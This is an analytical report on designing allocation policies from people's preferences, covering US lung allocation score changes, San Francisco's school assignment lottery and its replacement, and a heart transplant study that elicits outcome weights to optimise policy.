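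Type O patients received 11.6% more transplants in the next three months, according to the OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale*. The median distance was 417 nautical miles, close to the forecast.

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared adults waiting in the six and a half months before the repair with those waiting in the six and a half months after it. The comparison adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. Before the repair, type O patients received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of type A patients. After it, they received them at 0.52 times the type A rate from before the repair, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%).

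The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the new points had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants.

| Estimate for March to September 2023 | Original points | Repaired points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transplants to type O patients | 696 | 754 |
| Transplants to type A patients | 728 | 679 |
| Deaths or removals for sickness, type O | 62.7 | 58.1 |
| Deaths or removals for sickness, types A and B | 39.8 | 44.6 |
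| Deaths or removals for sickness, all types | 104.5 | 104.6 |

If these estimates are right, the repair led to about five fewer deaths among type O patients and about five more among patients of types A and B, so it saved no lives overall. The case for it therefore has to rest on fairness between blood types. The network had promised to help patients whose biology makes them hard to match, and the original points had failed to meet that objective.

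The change in blood type points also unintentionally reduced a disparity by height. Before the change, patients 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of patients 160 cm tall, and afterwards at 1.42 times. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing one attribute in a combined score alters the influence of all the others, sometimes in unexpected ways. Another change could just as well widen a disparity.

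These estimates come from comparing two periods, so changes in donors or in doctors' behaviour could explain part of the difference. The results were much the same when the researchers used only the first four months of each period. The researchers work for the registry whose simulator had the error, although their findings are not especially favourable to the score. They stress that type O patients still had the least access after the repair, and that the score was not designed to equalise transplant rates.

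Whether the remaining gap is a failure depends on what "equitable access" means, and the survey did not include that question. The committee evidently still saw a problem two years later. According to minutes published by the OPTN (2025), it met on 14 October 2025 to plan a response to concerns about type O patients' access to lungs.

### Longer journeys and skipped patients

Two days later, the network's Board gave the committee a different problem, the growing distance between donor and transplant hospitals. The median had risen from 193 nautical miles before the score to 344 in its first three months, and it rose further after the repair. Both the public and the committee had given distance little weight in 2020, so longer journeys were predictable, but the people surveyed had not had to organise the flights.

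The local organisations that recover organs are supposed to offer lungs in the order of the score, but the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, was concerned that they were skipping patients. In 2024 about 15% of lungs went to someone out of turn, and in a preliminary analysis the agency linked the rise in skipping to the new score.

A possible reason is that placing lungs had become more complicated. According to the OPTN (2025) minutes for 30 October, the first 25 places on a typical list used to involve about eight hospitals and now involved about 15. A hospital has an hour to answer the first offer, and each later place gets another 30 minutes, so reaching the twentieth could take around 11 hours. An organisation short of time might call a hospital that usually accepts offers.

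The committee wasn't convinced. Most skipping happened near the top of the list, before an organisation had contacted many hospitals. A few organisations accounted for most cases, and some cases had innocent causes, such as a hospital turning down lungs at the last minute. Members preferred to deal with those organisations directly, offer lungs to several hospitals at once, and implement efficiency measures the Board had already approved.

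### The 2026 reweighting

The Board had asked whether more weight on distance would help. The first simulations suggested that it would shorten journeys but probably increase deaths on the waiting list and make access worse for type O patients. Further simulations tested steeper distance scales. One of these scales, with a weight of 15, reduced the median distance by about 100 nautical miles and the number of hospitals near the top of the list from 16 to 14. Estimated deaths rose slightly, within the margin of error.

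On 17 November, all 12 committee members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged and watch the trend, according to minutes from the OPTN (2025). The Vice Chair then asked which option they would choose if the Board insisted on a change. Nine chose the weight of 15 and three abstained.

Three days later the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15 as an emergency measure, according to OPTN (2025) minutes. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, along with a steeper distance scale. All the other weights shrank by the same proportion, so urgency and survival each fell from 25 to 23.6 and blood type fell from 5 to 4.7. The trade-offs between medical attributes therefore stayed the same, but a given difference in distance rating now counts 59% more relative to any of them (15/10 × 90/85), not including the effect of the new scale.

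One argument for the change is that a somewhat worse list that organisations follow could serve patients better than an ideal one they ignore. A score has no effect on lungs allocated out of turn, so if 15% of lungs bypass the list, the weights apply only to the other 85%. HRSA's representatives also argued that continuous distribution was meant to allow quick adjustments, that the estimated change in deaths was small and speculative, and that skipping exposed the network to lawsuits.

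Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, criticised the change in a public comment but later partly revised his view. He thinks giving distance more weight may reduce the incentive to delay listing patients until they are extremely sick, and that this could save years of life that the usual measures don't count.

The argument from compliance depends on the new weight making organisations follow the list, and there was little evidence that it would. Skipping had already fallen almost to its earlier level without any change to the score. Board members worried that the improvement might last only while people were watching. That is plausible, but it is no reason to think that five more points for distance would make the improvement last. The OPTN's own proposal, *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, says the change will not completely end skipping.

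The new weights may also hurt patients most in the region with the smallest compliance problem. HRSA's representative told the committee that compliance had declined mainly in the Northeast and Midwest and not in the West, where the 2023 score had changed allocation little. In a comment on the proposal, directors of lung programmes in California and Washington cite a 2026 analysis by Valapour and colleagues. It found that West Coast hospitals already had about 30% fewer available donors than those in the Midwest, after adjustment, and that the new weights would more than double the gap between the best- and worst-placed hospitals. The directors have an obvious interest, and the analysis is a projection.

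### The dispute over who decides

Patient groups object to the process as well as the weights. In a letter signed by 17 other organisations, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked why the Board had overridden its expert committee and whether the public would get to comment. The foundation has since joined with the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation to oppose the change.

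The Board's emergency procedure allowed it to act before inviting comments. The comment period ran until 3 July 2026, and under the resolution the change lapses after 12 months unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it. The Board has the authority to overrule a committee, and its job includes weighing things that specialists may neglect. But it had given the committee about five weeks, and according to the minutes, the short timetable limited the modelling. An undetected simulator error had misled the committee in 2021, so there was good reason to take longer.

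LifeLink of Florida, an organisation that recovers organs, accepts the Board's authority but wants it to explain why it departed from the committee's advice. Darren Lahrman, who signed its comment, had attended the November meeting as a Board member. It is also unclear how freely the Board chose. In October an HRSA representative said the agency would not tell the committee which policy to make, yet minutes from the OPTN (2026) describe the change as a response to an HRSA directive.

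The 2020 survey doesn't settle the dispute. Respondents ranked efficiency last on average, and their answers were closer to the old weight of 10 than to the new weight of 15. A defender of the change could reply that they were never told what their answers meant in miles, hours or skipped patients. Nobody asked them again with that information, which would have tested this reply.

### What monitoring can detect

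An HRSA representative told the committee that data on the effects of a change would be available after about two months. That may be long enough to measure distances and out-of-turn offers, but it is too short to detect a change in deaths. In Lyden and colleagues' first period, 92 adults died or became too sick for a transplant over about 200 days, or roughly 28 in two months. If that number rose by half, to 42, the difference from the previous two months would be 14, with a standard deviation of about √(28 + 42), or 8.4. At 1.7 standard deviations, the rise would fall short of the usual threshold for ruling out chance. A longer baseline would help, but a rise of a few per cent would still take years to detect.

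A registry representative made a similar point about small numbers and added that counting deaths could miss part of the harm, because patients who wait longer may survive to transplant in much worse condition. Small groups are even harder to monitor. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a laboratory that matches donors and patients, commented that he had seen no modelling for patients with antibodies against most donors. The committee found the type O error because the group was large and it had both a forecast and a plan to check it. Without a forecast for patients with these antibodies, the committee would have no expected number to compare with if their transplants fell.

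### The pause for other organs

The network had meant to use continuous distribution for every organ, and its kidney and liver committees had already run value exercises. In 2025 HRSA told it to pause this work until it had dealt with organs going to patients out of turn. The pause was still in place in January 2026, when HRSA published *A Year in Review* (2026). If the work resumes, the committees will have to decide whether answers people gave years earlier still reflect their views. They could also ask people which outcomes they want, rather than which patients should come first, as surveys like the lung one do.

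## School assignment in San Francisco and the limits of choosing from a fixed list

In the lung survey, a committee had to turn people's ratings into a score, which could introduce many errors. San Francisco's public school district (SFUSD) skips this step. It asks families to rank the schools they want and feeds those rankings directly into an algorithm that assigns places. The system uses no learned models of families' preferences, so its failure to meet the district's goals can't be due to a badly fitted model.

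### How the district assigns places

The system dates from the 2011–12 school year. Families can apply to any of the 72 elementary schools, which run about 150 programmes between them, and can rank as many programmes as they like. If too many children apply to a programme, the district goes by priority. Awadelkarim, Seshadri and colleagues (2023), in *Rank-heterogeneous preference models for school choice*, give the order:

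1. children with an older sibling at the school
2. children from the school's attendance area who already go to a district pre-kindergarten there
3. children from neighbourhoods with low average test scores, known as CTIP1 areas
4. other children from the attendance area
5. everyone else

A random number breaks most remaining ties, which is why parents call the system "the lottery".

Since 2019 the district has used an algorithm called deferred acceptance. Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one place each. Ana and Ben rank X first, and Chloe ranks Y first. Ben has a sister at X, so the algorithm holds that place for him and moves Ana to her second choice, Y. Ana has priority at Y because she lives in a CTIP1 area, and Chloe has none, so Ana displaces Chloe. Chloe's second choice is X, where Ben has higher priority, so she ends up at Z. No place is final until every child has one, so Ana lost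 nothing by trying X first. Economists call such a rule strategyproof because no family can get a better place by misreporting its preferences.

Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues (2022) write in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* that the algorithm used until 2018 lacked this property. The algorithm was a modified form of top trading cycles, a method in which families in effect swap their priorities. The researchers, who were helping the district redesign its policy, recommended the change.

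The district's first goal for the system was to reverse racial isolation and stop underserved students from being concentrated in the same schools. The district also promised transparency at every stage and equitable access to what schools offer.

### Segregation, access and trust

By December 2018 the school board had concluded that segregation had grown since the system began. Just over half of elementary pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, a common measure of poverty, but Allman and colleagues report that the share at more than 70% of schools differed from the district average by over 15%. San Francisco Public Press' *As Parents Get More Choice, S.F. Schools Resegregate* reports that most families, meanwhile, had their first choice by June.

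Families' choices may not have caused all of the increase in segregation, since the city's neighbourhoods are also segregated and its population was changing. But many schools had become more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them, which is hard to explain unless those choices played some part.

In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) tried to explain the failure. They used policy documents and the economics literature to work out what the designers wanted and assumed, then compared this with families' experience. They interviewed 13 parents by phone, coded 128 Reddit posts by 83 people who had used the system, and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

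| Goal | What the design assumed | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and predictability | Families get clear information and report their preferences honestly | Information is hard to find, some parents try to game the system, and many distrust the results |
| Equity and diversity | All families can take part equally and use any school | Time, language and money limit what some families can do |
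| Better schools | Families judge quality accurately, and schools can respond to competition | Reputation and stereotypes drive demand, and underserved schools can't afford to compete |
| Community | Local schools have room for siblings and neighbours | Popular schools do not |

None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one said. Another had heard from some parents that it was best to list as many schools as possible, and from others that listing only two would improve the odds.

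Robertson and colleagues believed the algorithm was strategyproof, so they attributed attempts to game it to poor information. If Allman and colleagues are right about the version used until 2018, some parents were right to suspect that ranking schools honestly could lose them a place, although the tricks they shared may not have worked.

Families in CTIP1 areas ranked 5.5 schools on average, and other families ranked 11.6. Robertson and colleagues suggest that longer lists may be a sign of strategy, but families who rank honestly also have good reason to list many schools in case they miss their top choices. The difference probably has more to do with who had time to research schools, which one parent compared to a full-time job. Families with CTIP1 priority also needed fewer backups, because 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of other families. In 2018–19, however, white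 families listed 15.9 programmes on average and African American families 3.4, and Allman and colleagues found similar gaps after accounting for CTIP1 status, so the priority can't be the whole explanation.

The 96% alone overstates the priority's success. Children who had the priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% for other children. The average at the priority children's neighbourhood schools was 31.6%, so choice and priority together closed about half of the gap. Test results also depend on pupils' circumstances, so they are only a rough guide to what a school offers.

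The interviews are weaker evidence about the families the district most wanted to help. All 12 parents who gave their background lived in households with at least one bachelor's degree. Only one reported a low income, and none was Black. One parent did describe a district counsellor suggesting a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs, although the family had no car. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't explain why preferences differ by race and income.

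### The objection to a fixed list

In their earlier paper, Robertson and Salehi used this case to argue more generally against three assumptions: that people have fixed preferences over the available options, that these preferences capture everything people need, and that combining the preferences gives a good result for the group.

Families form their preferences by touring schools, searching the web and asking friends, which takes time and depends on whom they know. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a few schools seen as the "best", often those with more white and well-off pupils. Parents who had struggled to make a list still defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests. Robertson and Salehi worry that treating lists as people's true values makes such views harder to question.

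A ranking also leaves out why a family chose a school. Suppose two families in a poor neighbourhood both rank the same distant school first. One loves its music teaching. The other would much rather stay nearby, but the local school keeps losing its teachers. If both children get in, the district records both families as satisfied, though the second still has no good school near home. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council had asked for strong programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for one. Parents could not make this request on a form that only let them rank existing schools.

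Satisfying every family's preferences might still not help the group as a whole. If 50 rich families all prefer one school and 50 poor families all prefer another, an algorithm can give every child their first choice and leave the schools completely segregated by income. Robertson and Salehi report that San Francisco's schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had received their first choice.

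The council also reported that Black pupils face racism in racially diverse classrooms, so a Black family may have a good reason to avoid a school even if enrolling there would improve the district's integration figures. The case therefore doesn't show that the district should override such preferences. The district wanted both satisfied families and integrated schools. These goals can conflict, and when they do, a ranking algorithm follows the families' lists.

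Robertson and Salehi think collecting preferences can still build trust when people have fairly equal power. They cite the Pittsburgh food project as an example, though that project left out the people who ate the food. For schools, they suggest letting families weight factors such as closeness or language teaching, give their views on the order of priorities, and debate the goals in public. Unlike rankings, weights would show the district that many families want a good school nearby. But the list of factors is also fixed, so someone still has to decide what goes on it.

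### Why the problem carries over to learned models

A learned model would not have avoided this failure, because it would have learned from the same choices. Awadelkarim and colleagues fitted such models to San Francisco families' rankings. They treat a ranking as a series of choices, first from all the programmes and then from those left. If a programme's score is V, the chance that a family picks it next is

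P(programme j) = exp(Vⱼ) / (sum of exp(Vₖ) over all remaining programmes k)

With two programmes left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If three programmes score 2, 1 and 0, the top one has a 67% chance of being picked first. The middle one then has a 73% chance of being picked second, so the chance of that whole ranking is 49%.

The score includes distance and whether a school bus connects the two areas, but not whether the family has a car. One weight can reflect several reasons, as with waiting time in the kidney interviews, so the district could not tell from the weight on distance which families a new bus route would help.

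The researchers improved their predictions considerably by letting each choice depend on the schools a family had already ranked. But their models learned a separate score for each school and type of programme from past rankings, so they could not score new ones. The researchers had to exclude programmes that first appeared in the test year, which removed 804 households from the test data. A district considering a new kind of school would have the same problem, because no family would have ranked it yet.

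### Replies to the objection

Rankings contain some information about what families need. A family that lists only nearby schools may have no way to reach others, and one that lists only Cantonese programmes probably wants Cantonese. Rankings can also show that something is wrong with the options. In 2013–14, 54% of kindergarten applicants left their attendance area school off their list. But a district could use that figure to justify either investing in an unpopular school or closing it. It would have to talk to families to find out which they wanted.

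Defenders can also say, largely correctly, that the algorithm did not create the shortage of good schools, since any assignment rule has to share out the same places. In 2020, families at workshops in the Bayview, a neighbourhood in the southeast, told the district that assignment rules would matter far less if every school were good. But the rule can affect the schools over time. Rachel Norton, then a board member, argued in KTVU's *SFUSD board rejects effort to change assignment process* that helping families leave struggling neighbourhoods had a "pretty devastating" effect on the schools there. The district also deserves some blame for expecting an assignment rule to reverse segregation.

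The most practical reply is that a district can keep the rankings and change the priorities. *School Choice and Segregation* (Rothstein, Umosen and Walters, 2026) found that in nearby Oakland, priorities that help low-income students get into preferred schools in richer areas could sharply reduce segregation without lowering the overall share of students offered a preferred school.

In San Francisco, strengthening the priority for CTIP1 families could do little because nearly all of them already got their first choice. But only about 15% of all applicants, and 53% of Black applicants, had that priority, so a different priority could reach many more families. Allman and colleagues tested several policies by simulating how families would rank schools under each.

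Dividing the city into zones and reserving places for particular groups cut the share of racial minority pupils in mid-to-high-poverty schools from 29% to 11%. The average journey fell from 1.39 to 1.29 miles, but the share of children given one of their top three programmes fell from 80% to 59%. Redesigning the priorities while keeping city-wide choice could also meet the diversity targets and preserve more choice, but the average journey rose to 1.91 miles and families could predict their assignments no better than before.

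In *School choice in San Francisco*, the economist Alvin Roth (2026) quotes the abstract of the final study, published in November 2026, which concludes that no policy beats another on every goal. So the reply rebuts the claim that rankings must lead to segregation, at least in simulations that assume families will keep choosing as they did before. Changing priorities doesn't help families who want a better school where they live, because it only changes who gets the existing places.

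### The replacement

The 2018 resolution only started a redesign of the system and changed nothing immediately, according to SFUSD (2018). Both papers by Robertson and her co-authors describe the vote as a decision to stop using the system. In December 2020 the board voted 6 to 1 for a zone policy, under which families would choose among the schools in their part of the city. The new system was to start in 2022–23 at the earliest.

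The board had not approved a map, and drawing one proved difficult. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo found in *Optimization Meets Participation* that no map could meet all of the district's ideal requirements, such as exact racial balance between zones. Until people had seen what was possible, they also struggled to say how much balance they would give up. The researchers therefore generated maps, asked for reactions, adjusted the requirements and generated more. This is one answer to the fixed-list objection, because participants can change the options as they go. But the researchers worked out the requirements mainly with district staff, and a new map can't improve the schools themselves.

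After earlier delays, the district announced in April 2025 that zones would not begin in 2026–27. A spokesperson told The Frisc that balancing the budget and installing new administrative software came first (*SFUSD replacement for stressful school lottery delayed again*). The zones never came into use. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026), staff concluded from the zone work that the goals compete, that assignment rules alone do little for diversity, and that even large zones could not guarantee every child a place near home unless the district also moved programmes. At the same session, a board member said that applying elsewhere is a preference in some neighbourhoods and "a way out" in others, much as Robertson and Salehi had argued six years earlier.

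On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5 to 2 to replace the lottery with neighbourhood schools. Every family would have a guaranteed place near home and could still apply to city-wide programmes, such as language immersion. The board rejected a version that would also have let families apply to other neighbourhoods' schools. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that in a survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said the rejected version would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the chosen one.

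Board members had a reason to go against the survey. Matt Alexander argued that the lottery lets some families escape their schools without fixing those schools. Parents at the meeting replied that narrowing the choice could hurt poorer families and those in the southeast most. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* that families had also complained that neither version dealt with inequities in underserved neighbourhoods. The survey had again given them a fixed list to choose from, this time of policies.

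The district says it will invest in every neighbourhood's schools, starting with the most underserved, which is close to what the African American Parent Advisory Council asked for. Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many families doubt this will work. If the money comes late or does too little, the children with the weakest local schools will lose the most. In 2017 about three quarters of students with CTIP1 priority enrolled outside the CTIP1 areas, and under the new plan most of the schools such students could have chosen would no longer be open to them.

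The lottery is still running, and according to SFUSD (2026), the board will hold its final vote on the new system on 13 April 2027, with the system starting for children who enrol for 2028–29. Meanwhile, the district is holding community workshops with childcare and interpreters, which should make it easier for parents to say what a ranking form leaves out. But the board chose the new system's direction before the workshops began, so parents may find it easier to influence the boundaries and the spending than to regain a wider choice of schools.

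## A heart transplant study that asks about outcomes instead of patients

A school ranking form records which school each family wants, but not how much extra travel across the city the family thinks would be worth accepting for less segregation. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people about trade-offs of that sort for US heart transplants. Participants compared two sets of results that the national system might produce in a year, rather than two patients. A computer then searched for an allocation policy that would score well according to their answers.

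### Ends and means

The researchers distinguish ends, meaning what the system should achieve, from means, such as which patient gets a particular heart. They took the distinction from *FutureMatch* (Dickerson and Sandholm, 2015), which describes a method for kidney exchange. In that method, experts choose an objective, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible, and a computer learns from past data how to meet it. In Dickerson and Sandholm's experience, people are poor at working out how to meet the objective themselves.

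An example in *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Two patients could use an available type O heart. One has type AB blood and would benefit slightly more, and the other has type O blood and can accept only type O hearts. Someone comparing the two patients might reasonably choose the type AB patient. But if the next heart is type A, it will be wasted, because the only patient who could have used it already has a heart. The total benefit is then 10, compared with 19 if the type O patient gets the first heart and the type AB patient gets the second. A survey respondent can't know which hearts will arrive next week, but a computer can estimate this from records.

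Answers about patients can also be hard to interpret. In a survey on heart allocation, a patient's past organ donation received a weight of 13.9%. In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) think the weight should be zero if the pool of patients is fixed, but point out that a reward might encourage more people to donate. We can't tell from the 13.9% whether respondents wanted more donations or thought donors deserve something in return.

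### What participants compared

The researchers chose six outcomes with help from clinical experts. A question from the study looked like this:

| Outcome | Option A | Option B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
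| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for hard-to-match patients (type O, or antibodies against more than half of donors) | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

The screen also converted these figures into numbers of people. Option B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants therefore saw the size of the trade-off before choosing A, B or "too close to call", whereas respondents to the lung survey rated the importance of attributes without seeing any quantities.

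### Narrowing down the weights

The model is again a linear utility, or weighted sum. Each outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose for simplicity that only life years and waiting list survival count, with weights w and 1 − w. The researchers' scales run from 5 to 22 life years and from 50% to 100% survival. Profile X offers 18.6 life years and 80% survival, which is (0.8, 0.6) on those scales. Profile Y offers 15.2 life years and 90% survival, or (0.6, 0.8). If the person picks X, then

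0.8w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w)

so w is above 0.5, and one answer has removed half of the possible weights. The next question should split what is left, so it offers two profiles that someone with w = 0.75 would find equally good: 21.8 years with 58.5% survival, or 20.1 years with 72.7%. If the person picks 20.1 years and the higher survival, w must lie between 0.5 and 0.75.

With six outcomes, each answer removes part of the set of possible weights along a plane, so this is called a cutting-plane method. The algorithm places each cut through the centre of the remaining set, across the direction in which the weights are least certain. A small tolerance keeps a slightly inconsistent answer from excluding the true weights.

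Cutting planes work fast in practice, but nobody can say in advance how many questions they will need. So if 30 questions haven't determined the weights, the algorithm switches to a method called sieving. Sieving starts with millions of profiles, constructed so that a person's favourite has its scaled outcomes in the same proportions as their weights. Finding the favourite therefore reveals the weights. The algorithm first discards every profile that the earlier cuts have ruled out. In each round, it draws a small random sample, asks for comparisons until it can rank the sample, and removes all the profiles that the ranking rules out. For instance, someone who prefers (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8) must also prefer (0.8, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.87), so the algorithm can remove (0.5, 0.87) without asking about it. On average, a round removes at least half of the remaining profiles.

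Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if the answers follow a weighted sum without error, the learned weights end up within a chosen distance ε of the true ones. For d outcomes, the expected number of questions is at most 30 plus an amount proportional to

d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε))

They also proved that any method needs at least roughly d × log(1/ε) questions in the worst case. Each question has three possible answers, so Q questions can distinguish at most 3^Q sets of weights. With six outcomes and ε = 0.05, there are roughly 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sets to tell apart, which takes at least 14 questions.

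In simulations with six outcomes, sieving alone needed more than 100 questions to get precise weights, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. Combining the two methods took fewer questions than using either alone. Another algorithm was about as fast but made larger errors when the simulated people answered inconsistently.

### Why a weighted sum

The researchers defend the weighted sum partly with a theorem about utilities that are assumed only to be monotone, meaning that improving an outcome never makes a profile worse. Under that weaker assumption, finding the profile with the highest combined utility for even two people can take a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

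In the proof, two people each have a private list of acceptable sets of outcomes. Each set contains half of all the outcomes, and a person is satisfied only if every outcome in at least one set on their list reaches a fixed level. With 20 outcomes there are 184,756 possible sets, and learning that one is on a person's list reveals nothing about the others. An algorithm may therefore have to check a large share of the possible sets to find one that is on both lists.

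The theorem is a good reason to assume some structure, but not necessarily a weighted sum, since a formula with a threshold or diminishing returns for each outcome also has structure. Exponential growth is hardly an obstacle in this study, because there are only 20 ways to choose half of the six outcomes. Whether the weighted sum is good enough depends more on how well it predicts people's answers.

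### Who answered, and how well the model predicted them

The researchers shared the survey with members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, and 22 quit after an average of eight questions. Of those who finished, 14 had doctorates and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The published demographics don't show whether any of them was a patient, a donor's relative or a transplant professional. Zilberstein and colleagues note that 26 is about the number of large US heart transplant centres, but that isn't evidence of whom the 26 people represent.

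People with a stake in the result might also answer less honestly. Anagnostides and colleagues expect small rural hospitals to favour sending hearts further and urban ones to favour keeping them close. Asking about outcomes doesn't remove the incentive to answer dishonestly, because an urban hospital's staff could still exaggerate how much they care about distance.

Participants needed 40 comparisons on average (range 17 to 74). Each then answered ten new, randomly chosen comparisons. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the 12 that were "too close to call". The study repeated no questions, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from participants' inconsistency. It also reports no simple benchmark, such as the accuracy of always predicting the profile with more life years.

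Accuracy rises to 93.6% if a prediction counts as correct whenever the model scores the person's choice no more than 0.1 below the alternative. That margin is generous. With the participants' average weights, option B in the sample question scores about 0.08 higher than option A, so the prediction would count as correct whichever option the person chose.

Thirteen participants had explained at least one of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models these explanations and the participants' earlier answers, and asked the models to predict the new answers.

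| Method | Accuracy for these 13 people |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 65% to 73% |
| Language model that also sees the weighted sum's prediction | 72% to 79% |
| Weighted sum when its lead is above 0.1, otherwise the language model | 75% to 78% |

None of the language models beat the weighted sum, although the best came within four answers out of 130. Two of the three were small models (GPT-5.4-mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters), so a stronger one might do better. The algorithm had also chosen its questions to estimate the weights of a weighted sum, so they may have been less useful for detecting a threshold or a firm limit.

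### The weights and what they imply

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation | Change worth one extra life year per heart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1 year |
| Survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 | 4 percentage points |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 11 points |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 15 points |
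| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 0.16 | 13 points |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 540 miles |

The last column is calculated from the weights and the range of each scale. Under the average weights and the conversions shown on the participants' screen, one death on the waiting list counts as much as about 18 years of life gained. Nobody appears to have asked the participants whether they accept that rate.

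The averages also hide large disagreements. The weight on hard-to-match patients has a standard deviation well above its mean, and since weights can't be negative, a few people must have given this outcome far more weight than the others did. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged everyone's weights, which maximises the group's total utility, but they acknowledge that the weights could be combined in other ways.

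It is hard to know how well people understood the profiles. A heart must reach its recipient within about four hours, and a longer journey raises the risk that the transplant fails, but a layperson shown a distance in miles may not realize this. Many profiles were also far from anything the system could produce. Options A and B had waiting list survival of 53.5% and 67.4%, while every policy the researchers later simulated had about 87%. The researchers used hypothetical profiles so that the weights would remain usable if medicine or the supply of hearts changed. This works if people value every percentage point equally. If they don't, their answers about a move from 53% to 67% are a poor guide to the value of a move from 87% to 88%.

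### The optimised policy

The researchers then used the average weights as the objective for a computer-designed policy. They took records of US patients and donors from January to March 2019 and calculated, with hindsight, which patient should have received each heart to maximise the elicited utility. They trained a neural network to imitate those choices without information about later events. In simulations of April to December 2019, they compared the network with current US policy, which sorts patients by urgency, blood type and distance, and with a "greedy" rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

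| Outcome | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Best possible in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
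| Average distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The optimised policy does better than the current one on everything except distance. But the 0.95 and the 0.66 are both measured by the elicited utility. They show that the computer came close to the best policy by these weights, but they aren't evidence that the weights are right. If the participants had cared only about short flights, the same method would have looked for a policy with short flights and scored it on that. A more direct test would be to show people the outcomes in this table, without labels, and ask which policy they prefer. The study doesn't report such a test.

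The two ratios also depend on where the scales start. If the survival scale began at 0% instead of 50%, with each percentage point worth the same as before, every policy's utility would rise by 0.28. The ratios would become 0.97 and 0.79, though no patient's treatment would have changed. The share of the gap between current policy and the best possible one that each alternative closes doesn't depend on the starting point. The optimised policy closes 84% of that gap, and the greedy rule closes 77% without using the survey. In this simulation, most of the improvement comes from counting life years, and using the survey mainly raises the transplant rate for the two disadvantaged groups.

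### How far to trust the simulated gain

About nine tenths of the optimised policy's advantage over the current one comes from life years, so the result depends heavily on how the simulator measures them. For each transplant, the simulator counts the life years that a statistical model predicts. The optimised policy uses predictions of the same kind to choose patients, which favours it. Suppose 100 waiting patients would each really gain 8 years, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 years. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 15.5 years on average. If a policy picks that patient, the simulator counts 15.5 years, but the patient gains 8. The current policy doesn't choose patients by these predictions, so its life years aren't inflated in this way.

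The errors are probably large. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026) report in *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* that the best models of how long a transplanted heart will last score around 0.6 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every pair of patients is in the right order. They also show that a high score wouldn't be enough. A model that ranks 99 of 100 patients correctly but puts the one who would benefit least at the top scores 0.98, and that patient would get the heart.

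The simulator also leaves out much of what hospitals do. In the experiments for *Learning Potentials*, the paper that supplied the optimisation method, hospitals accept every offer. Anagnostides and colleagues report that real hospitals accept fewer than 1% of heart offers. The group knows that this matters and has built a simulator that can vary how often hospitals refuse, described in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues, 2025).

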